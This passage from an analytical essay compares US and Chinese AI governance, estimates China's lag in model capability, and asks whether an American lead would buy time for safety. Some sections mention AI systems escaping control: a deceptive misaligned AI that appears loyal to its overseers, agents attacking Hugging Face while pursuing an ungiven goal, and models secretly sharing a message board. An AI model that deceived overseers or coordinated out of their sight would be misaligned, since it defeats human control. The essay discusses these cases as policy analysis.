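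The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that regulators can still use it to judge companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A separate policy from May requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. China still had no comprehensive AI law in early December, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

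Beijing has more power to stop a project than China's written laws suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Investors had expected it to raise about $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Chinese leaders could probably close an AI laboratory in a day, but they could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

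The United States has no single office in charge of AI. OhmyNews describes security policy as split among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, while state laws and companies' own policies cover what Congress has not. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's final law is similar, and Illinois has also passed a law. These laws should help officials notice a problem, but California's does not let them order a company to stop training a model, and even the maximum fine is small for a company that has raised billions.

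President Trump announced a voluntary accord on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An honest auditor could make it harder for executives to miss or hide a warning. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and some experts told the Vietnamese newspaper Nhân Dân that self-supervision was not enough.

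A frightened president might still invoke emergency powers and send federal agents to a data centre, leaving the courts to decide later whether that was legal. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and the government held the mills for most of that time. Eight weeks would be long enough to shut down a training run and examine the model.

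The legal difference between the United States and China may matter less in an obvious emergency than in the months before one, when an American official would need a statute to stop a project and a Chinese official might need only a phone call.

### Would they be willing?

The American government has rejected a general slowdown. In September, when some Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess and pass AI safeguards, he replied that rushed regulation would mean America "will lose the race to China". CBS News reported that Trump dismissed that month's warnings as a "sick conspiracy". His post also told "traitors and leakers" to beware, which could discourage whistleblowers. Coxon's warning had reached the president, so in this case the process failed at the last step rather than the second.

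Trump sounded different by November. After meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects both remarks. He gave few details, and two months is a short time in which to judge whether he has changed his mind. Members of Congress were still demanding action later that month, when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

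China's leaders talk about the danger more readily. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that AI must always remain under human control. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system. Qing (2026) went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in *Qiushi*'s 16 November issue. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

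Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. As jacquesthibs points out, others may read it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The warning is a small part of a long essay about global governance, in which Qing complains about American export controls and the exclusion of poorer countries. Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not call for slowing AI development.

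Beijing has repeatedly rejected that idea. State newspapers called the American executives' September appeals a "coordinated play" and a "Cold War playbook". In November, the New York Times published an essay predicting that China would eventually panic about AI and restrain its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* compared the essay to a work of fiction. In Framework 3.0 itself, the standards committee calls promoting innovation the first priority. The government adviser Gao Wen said "Development is paramount" at the Hong Kong forum.

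However, Gao also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A government that refuses to slow the whole industry may still be willing to close one project that has gone wrong. Trump and Johnson's rejection of a moratorium is evidence that they would be reluctant to do this, but neither has said what he would do about an American system that had started to resist its operators.

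### The Party's fear of losing power

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies China's leadership, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power. An AI that nobody could control would threaten that power, so he expects the Party would want to suppress it and would place its own people in agencies and companies to watch for one. If he is right, the Party's concern for its own power, which makes many Westerners distrust it, would also make it more likely to stop a dangerous project.

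Chinese officials treat AI as a political threat. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Communist Party also has decades of practice at breaking up independent organisations before they grow strong. An American president would not want to lose power to a machine either, but might be slower to see a successful company's product as a threat to that power.

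But the threats Party officials describe mostly involve people using AI against China. Chen warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger Chinese infrastructure. Fu worries about deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 even counts foreign export controls that cut off supplies as an inherent safety risk of AI. A leader with these fears might decide that China needs a stronger AI of its own soon.

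The Party might also fail to recognise the rival. A misaligned system that was good at deception would appear loyal, and a Party that relied on it for surveillance, censorship and policing would lose a great deal by switching it off. Officials who had recommended the system would decide whether to report doubts about it. The leadership would have reason to act on bad news because it fears losing power, but that fear also gives subordinates a motive to withhold the news, as in Wuhan.

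Shih is probably right that Chinese leaders would move quickly against an AI they believed was escaping their control. But his argument gives much less reason to think they would find out in time. It is more persuasive about a crude early escape, which would cause obvious damage, than about a patient superintelligence.

### Telling promises from willingness

Most of the existing evidence consists of statements that commit a government to very little. Xi can warn about loss of control without shutting down any project, and Trump can endorse guardrails without saying what they would restrict. Even actual interventions can be misleading evidence of whether a government would stop a dangerous project of its own. China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did, but grounding a foreign company's aircraft is easier than grounding a domestic company's. China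 has also turned away Nvidia's H200 chips since Washington began to allow their sale. That probably slows Chinese AI, but the aim is to build a domestic chip industry.

Stronger evidence would be an order that hurt a leading domestic developer, came before anyone had died, and stayed in force while a foreign rival kept working. In China, the CAC might halt an unreleased DeepSeek model for deceiving its testers rather than for discussing Tiananmen. In the United States, the federal government might issue an order to OpenAI or xAI after an unfavorable audit, and the president might refuse to withdraw it when the company's investors complained. The pauses of 2026 don't count because the companies chose them.

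Drills, which Zhang's essay calls for, would also help. Either government could time how long it takes to shut off a data centre's power after an engineer's first report. An unannounced drill would be much more informative than a rehearsed one. How the engineer was treated afterwards would matter too. If the first Chinese employee to report a serious escape were promoted and the CAC published the report, that would be better evidence of change since Wuhan than another edition of the framework.

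A government willing to intervene would sometimes stop a project that turned out to be harmless, because it would have to act before it was sure. The nearest example so far is from 2023, when Beijing delayed Chinese companies' chatbots by several months while ChatGPT was already available elsewhere. The delay applied only to release, and the companies could keep training new models in the meantime.

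## How soon each country could build dangerous AI

A delay of several months, like the one Beijing imposed on chatbots in 2023, is about as long as the American lead in AI. Cruz puts that lead at six months. Sacks put it at six to nine months and added that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Published estimates range from about four months to two years. Others give the lead as a percentage difference in scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising.

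### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This is a lenient standard, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

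The lag of open models behind closed ones is currently similar to China's lag behind the United States because the best open models are Chinese. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would probably fall further behind, even though China could still build everything it could before. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

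CAISI (2026) got its figure of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro by comparing the model's estimated ability with the trend for American models. To estimate ability, CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

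On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro scored about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the gap between models varies by test. On one maths competition test, V4 Pro got 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick tests because V4 Pro had done badly on them.

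*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the WeirdML benchmark's team, found that across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models barely changed these gaps from mid-2024 onwards. The gap is probably wider on private tests because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public ones.

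But private tests can exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a private benchmark, may also have inflated American scores. About seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the gap in general ability in 2026, so Cruz and Sacks were roughly right.

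UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as an Anthropic model from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

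Newer figures disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Mint reported in September that Mozilla put the best open models 4.4 months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests China was catching up. The WeirdML team found that the overall gap had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

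A seven-month lag in any of these measurements means that the best Chinese model matches an American model from seven months ago, but China may take more or less time than that to match today's best American model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. NIST's July results show that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which was only a month old, but remained well behind the best American models.

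The measurements also depend on which models testers can access. Companies don't always release their most capable systems, and an AI could escape from a laboratory before its release. The gap between the best unreleased American and Chinese models matters most here, but there is no public measurement of it.

### Why a 3% gap can be a large one

Some figures make the race look nearly tied. Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

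A percentage like this depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro's score was 3% lower than GPT-5.5's on the maths competition and 44% lower on PortBench. When two models can answer nearly every question, their scores have to be close, even if one is much better at harder problems.

Percentage gaps in scores are also misleading on an index that combines many tests. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026 scores 158. GPT-4's score is only 20% lower, although the two models are three years apart and can do very different things. The four-month lag of open models corresponds to a gap of about 5%.

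In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best American one scored 65. This gap of 28% came less than two months after China Daily gave a figure of 3%. American companies had released better models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones.

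Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up while evaluations keep showing it months behind. Chinese models can improve very quickly without catching up if American models improve just as quickly.

### What chips alone would predict

The largest estimates of America's lead are based on computing power. Scott Alexander says in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that also writes about AI risk, more recently put the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. These figures leave out how well developers use their chips and how much they learn from each other, so they don't contradict the finding that the two countries' models are about seven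 months apart.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, such as checking whether a new method still works at a larger scale, rather than for final training runs. A company with few chips can therefore have excellent researchers and still be unable to test most of their ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

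American export controls help keep China short of chips, but smuggling weakens them. Alexander quotes forecasts for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if the US government let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips, only about twice as much. China has since turned away some of the chips the US government offered, so the last forecast may overstate how many China would buy.

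Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on this, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese-made chips are getting closer to Western ones in their specifications. However, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their software as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving to Huawei's chips.

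### How much does China learn from America?

Chips alone might put China one to two years behind the United States, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months. It attributes the difference to "drafting", which means China moves faster by following American companies, as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The article estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind, or about seven months further back than it is now.

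Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is probably the most valuable way to follow a leading developer. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way, while researchers have used about 4 billion tokens to distill the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on it.

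Distillation has limits. R1 scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science test, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Learning to reason in new situations also seems to take a lot of trial and error, which a developer has to run on its own chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest hacking tasks.

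American companies can also make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or not releasing their best models. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. If Chinese progress slows over the next year, that would be evidence that it depended on distillation, but it would be hard to separate the effect of these defences from that of the tighter rules on chips.

Published methods also help developers catch up, and sometimes knowing that a method exists is enough. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks using perhaps a tenth of the computing power, though the estimate of o1's computing power is little more than a guess. This also happens outside China. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,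 within seven months of its release.

Theft is the hardest part to assess because there is no good public estimate of how much Chinese companies have gained from it. Spies could copy a model's parameters or a company's unpublished methods, which would save far more work than reading its papers. A single theft could suddenly eliminate the lead, and none of the estimates above would predict it.

Chinese developers also contribute ideas. DeepSeek has invented techniques that save computing power and publishes them, so American companies can copy them. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps the followers much more than the leaders. Without America, China would certainly go on building better models, but probably more slowly, and nobody knows how much more slowly.

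### If the leader stopped at month 18

An example with invented dates shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the leading country is on course to build a dangerous AI in month 24, and the follower stays six months behind.

If the leader continues, it builds dangerous AI at month 24. If it stops at month 18, the follower is where the leader was at month 12, so it still needs 12 months of progress. At its usual pace, the follower builds dangerous AI at month 30. If it moves at half speed because it has nobody to learn from, it needs 24 months instead and builds dangerous AI at month 42.

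But at month 18 the follower is still six months behind the leader's last model, so it could keep copying at full speed until it caught up at month 24. Only the last six months of progress would then go at half speed, taking 12 months, so the follower would build dangerous AI at month 36. To delay that until month 42, the leader would have to stop and also cut off access to everything it had built in the past six months.

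The size of the gap changes the dates as well:

| Follower's lag | Leader continues | Leader stops, follower keeps its pace | Follower slows after catching up | Follower slows at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| 6 months | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| 12 months | 24 | 36 | 42 | 54 |

The half speed is an assumption, since ChinaTalk estimates a lag and not a rate of progress. If losing the leader instead delayed the follower by the seven months that ChinaTalk estimates it gains by following, the follower would reach dangerous AI at month 37 in the six-month case. That is close to the half-speed result of month 36, but it doesn't show that half speed is right.

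The example also assumes that the same level of ability is dangerous in both countries and that progress is otherwise steady. It assumes that the leader recognises the danger six months ahead and stops its secret work as well as its public releases, and that the follower does not steal the leader's models, get many more chips or decide to stop too. If the follower responded to the leader's stopping by going 50% faster, it would reach the dangerous level only eight months later, at month 26.

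Holding back releases would have a different effect from stopping. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from. The American lead might therefore survive or even grow. But the American companies would still have a dangerous AI in their laboratories at month 24, and could lose control of it there.

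The equal-risk claim is therefore wrong about timing, at least for now. If both countries continue, a dangerous American system will probably exist several months before a Chinese one. Someone who cares only about delaying the danger should therefore want the Americans to stop. In the cases considered here, that would delay it by two months if China sped up and by much more if China slowed down, though people might not use the extra time to make AI safer. Stopping would also change who builds the system, which matters if the Chinese project is more likely to go wrong.

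### Would more chips mean faster self-improvement?

The American lead could grow quickly once AI systems do much of the research. A company with more chips could use more copies of its best AI as researchers and run more experiments, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was speeding up research noticeably but not dramatically, and expected that to change within a few years.

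How much the gap would widen depends on how much computing power speeds up research. Suppose America has 16 times as much computing power as China. American AI would improve four times as fast as China's if the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, but only twice as fast if it rises with the fourth root. Both rules are invented, and there is no good evidence about which is closer to the truth. Limits that more chips don't remove, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time, could also slow progress.

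A country's total can also be misleading, because no single company has all of it. If four American companies split the 16 units equally and each used three-quarters of its share to serve customers, each would have one unit left for research. The Chinese government could match any one of them by putting its country's one unit into a single research project. But it would have to switch off every other Chinese AI service, which is hard to imagine except in an emergency, and in an emergency the US government could pool American chips too.

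Alexander wrote in 2025 that, with few exceptions, the Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement, which would make a Chinese project to pursue it unlikely. That claim looks less reliable now that China's standards committee has warned that AI is starting to speed up its own progress.

If chips matter as much as Epoch AI suspects, an American AI would probably go from roughly human ability to superintelligence faster than a Chinese one. That would help the American government stay ahead, but it would also make the system harder to control, because its overseers would have less time to notice that something was wrong. This argument is based on how research works today and may not hold up, since no country has been through an intelligence explosion.

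### Would harm spread faster from one country's AI?

There is no evidence that a disaster caused by an American AI would unfold faster or slower than the same disaster caused by a Chinese one, and the speed at which software copies itself does not depend on where its developers live.

A model's ability and price affect the speed of an attack much more directly than its country of origin does. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its published code but not yet on users' computers. An American model at least as good at hacking, and without safeguards, could presumably do the same. How much time defenders have depends on how soon users get the update.

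The risk could also depend on what an AI is connected to. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of putting slightly weaker AI into factories, drones and tens of thousands of humanoid robots while America's better models stay in data centres. A system that already controlled machines could do physical damage sooner than one that first had to break into them. But a Chinese factory is just as exposed if its software was made in the United States.

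People might notice the harm sooner if an American company built the system, because American companies disclose more. But too few incidents are known to show which country's failures come to light sooner.

For some disasters, where the harm begins would matter more than where the AI was built. If someone used an American model to design a pathogen and released the pathogen in Wuhan, the first warning would have to come from doctors there.

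## Does a national lead buy time for safety?

America's lead could also affect how likely a catastrophe is. A country that is far enough ahead can slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, spend some months making it safer and still finish first. On this view, a larger American lead lowers the risk for everyone, including people in China, who would die along with Americans if the first superintelligence escaped human control.

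A national lead buys time for safety only if the lead is real and survives theft and distillation. The leading country must also recognise the dangerous moment and be willing to slow down, and its researchers must use the extra time to develop safety methods that work.

### Aschenbrenner's version and Amodei's

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that a national lead could give developers time for safety work. He wrote that they might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could trust their systems, or devote much of their computing power to safety research. America could use part of a lead of about two years to do this. If its lead were only two months, he thought it would have no margin and would almost certainly race on for fear of China's own intelligence explosion.

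He thought a safety treaty was unrealistic while the race was close, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a lasting advantage within months. He wanted America to pull so far ahead that China could see it would lose, and then to offer a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

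Amodei reached a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), though he wants to start slowing down now. He wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

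His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not want companies to stop training models.

Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead over China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he says that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

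### Is there enough of a lead to spend?

Amodei hopes that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But the American lead over China is only about seven months. By his own rule, American companies can't slow down that much unless their lead grows or China slows down too. Seven months is also much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one.

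ChinaTalk gives two reasons to think the position is better than this. It argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less American work to follow. It also adds about two months to the lead to account for models that American companies have built but not released.

The other reason is computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which means it can give up a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival does research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good. The American company could then slow to China's pace using only some of its chips and use the rest for safety work. If extra chips speed up research less than Parrack estimates, the company could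 spare fewer of them.

Theft could erase the lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and perhaps a finished model. If China then took fewer precautions, it could reach superintelligence before the United States. Parrack calls a lead that spies can erase overnight "functionally illusory" and wants companies to use the time gained from a slower pace to improve their security.

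That is sensible, but a pause could also make theft more damaging. If an American company stops for six months just after building a dangerous model, and Chinese spies copy the model on the first day of the pause, China could be up to six months ahead by the time the company resumes.

Distillation is easier to limit. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that its newest defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Even if a developer hides a model's reasoning, customers who have it write code on their computers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Coding is a large part of AI research, so this is some of the most useful material a rival could copy.

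Even a secure lead might never seem large enough. Qian asked several people in Washington how far ahead America should be before it slowed down, and none had a clear answer. When shown that Chinese models are behind, people often point to another Chinese advantage, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it can't use that power to train better models unless it also has the chips. If no lead is ever enough, people can always argue against slowing down by saying that America must get ahead first.

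### What safety rules would cost

Opponents of AI legislation often say that any restriction would let China jump ahead. Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk, though he was still looking for a way to regulate AI.

Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten in 2025 how much it would cost large AI developers to comply with laws that make them publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that did such tests at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company might pay $25 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of laws.

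A 2% cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If the tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, as Alexander thinks, and every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

His estimate is a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China. It doesn't show that the slowdown Amodei wants would have little effect on the lead, since that slowdown could take months. By the same arithmetic, a company that moved half its computing power to safety research, along the lines of Aschenbrenner's proposal, would lose roughly four to seven months, which could be America's entire actual lead.

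Some safety measures might even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that California's law makes companies report how they protect unreleased models, which should help against both spies and an AI trying to escape. Tracking devices on chips would make smuggling harder. He also complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of the race, such as Sacks, support selling advanced chips to China, which would damage the lead far more than the rules would.

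Parrack adds that careless speed also causes delays. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this delay, although nobody knows how much.

### Would the leader slow down in time?

A company can't use its lead at the right moment if it doesn't know when that moment has come. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months without knowing that the models shared what amounted to a message board. It found out only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Being one of the world's leading developers did not help OpenAI see the problem. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed earlier, which is a good reason to support Amodei's first step whatever one thinks about China.

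Recognising the danger may not be enough either. America started the Manhattan Project to get the bomb before Hitler did, but the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the project's leaders carried on once they could see that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. America had an enormous lead and did not use it to slow down. This is only one imperfect case, since the war with Japan gave America another reason to finish, but governments usually have some other reason to want a powerful weapon.

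AI companies have commercial reasons not to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed that it could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks new technologies tend to develop in whatever way makes money unless regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei may be sincere, but these incentives are a reason not to let Anthropic alone decide when to slow down.

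Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would all have to slow down, supported Amodei's slowdown proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump, who could make them slow down, has so far rejected it, and Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he admits that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but also makes the whole field move faster. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is describing his own company. He also proposes legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would be better evidence that America would use its lead for safety than any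 company's promise, because a company could not drop the limits when a rival came close.

### Would the extra time be enough?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to study the dangers that matter. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn more from them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he would do with the extra time, including alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

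He is probably right that an extra year is worth more now than it was in 2023, but his belief that a year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk is much less certain. If a reliable way to control a superintelligence is ten months away, a twelve-month lead is enough but a seven-month lead isn't. If it is thirty years away, as some of MIRI's statements suggest, neither lead is close to enough.

Partial progress on safety would still help. Better monitoring might catch an AI's clumsy attempt to escape, even if it could not contain a superintelligence. The lead-time argument is most convincing to people who think the problem is hard but manageable. People who think it is easy see no need for extra time, and people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism don't think a few months would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

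### After the first system is safe

Suppose America builds a superintelligence, slows down at the right moment and keeps it under control. A Chinese project seven months behind is still running, and it may not use the American safety methods. The lead has given Americans time to make their own system safe without making the Chinese one any safer.

Gwern asks people who want to win the AI race what they would do after winning. A win would show other countries that AGI is possible and give them a reason to hurry. During its year or so of supremacy, the United States could hack Chinese AI projects, or ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on China. It could also share its AI with China, or do nothing, enjoy the economic growth and wait for China to catch up. Gwern doubts that governments would choose any of the drastic options, and doesn't consider asking the AGI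 for an idea to be a plan.

Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer China once it knew it had lost. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei offers two milder answers. American companies could publish their safety methods for others to use, and safe AI could help defend people against AI that others build carelessly.

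Publishing the methods would take little effort and could make a Chinese system safer without anyone having to defeat China. It would work only if Chinese developers trusted the methods and could spare the time and resources to use them while trying to catch up. Defence is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether a safe superintelligence could stop a hostile one that appeared a few months later. Gwern's objection shows that a lead lowers the risk for everyone only if the leader has some way to deal with the second system. It doesn't show that a lead is useless.

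Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would be leading in. A country could have the model that scores best on a test but fewer robots or weaker cyber defences than its rival. To dominate anyone with AI-driven drones, it would also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield.

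Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei says in the passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided them.

That passage is weaker where it claims that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks. In the same essay, Amodei admits that Anthropic has had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. If American companies are not much more careful than Chinese ones, an American lead helps safety only when they use the extra time to work on safety.

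A very large lead could also provoke the kind of pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea that close races are dangerous into a simple mathematical model. It has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

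- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. This is the main way to get ahead when μ is small, because teams then differ little in capability. It helps little by comparison when μ is large and capabilities differ widely.

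Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. It values a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

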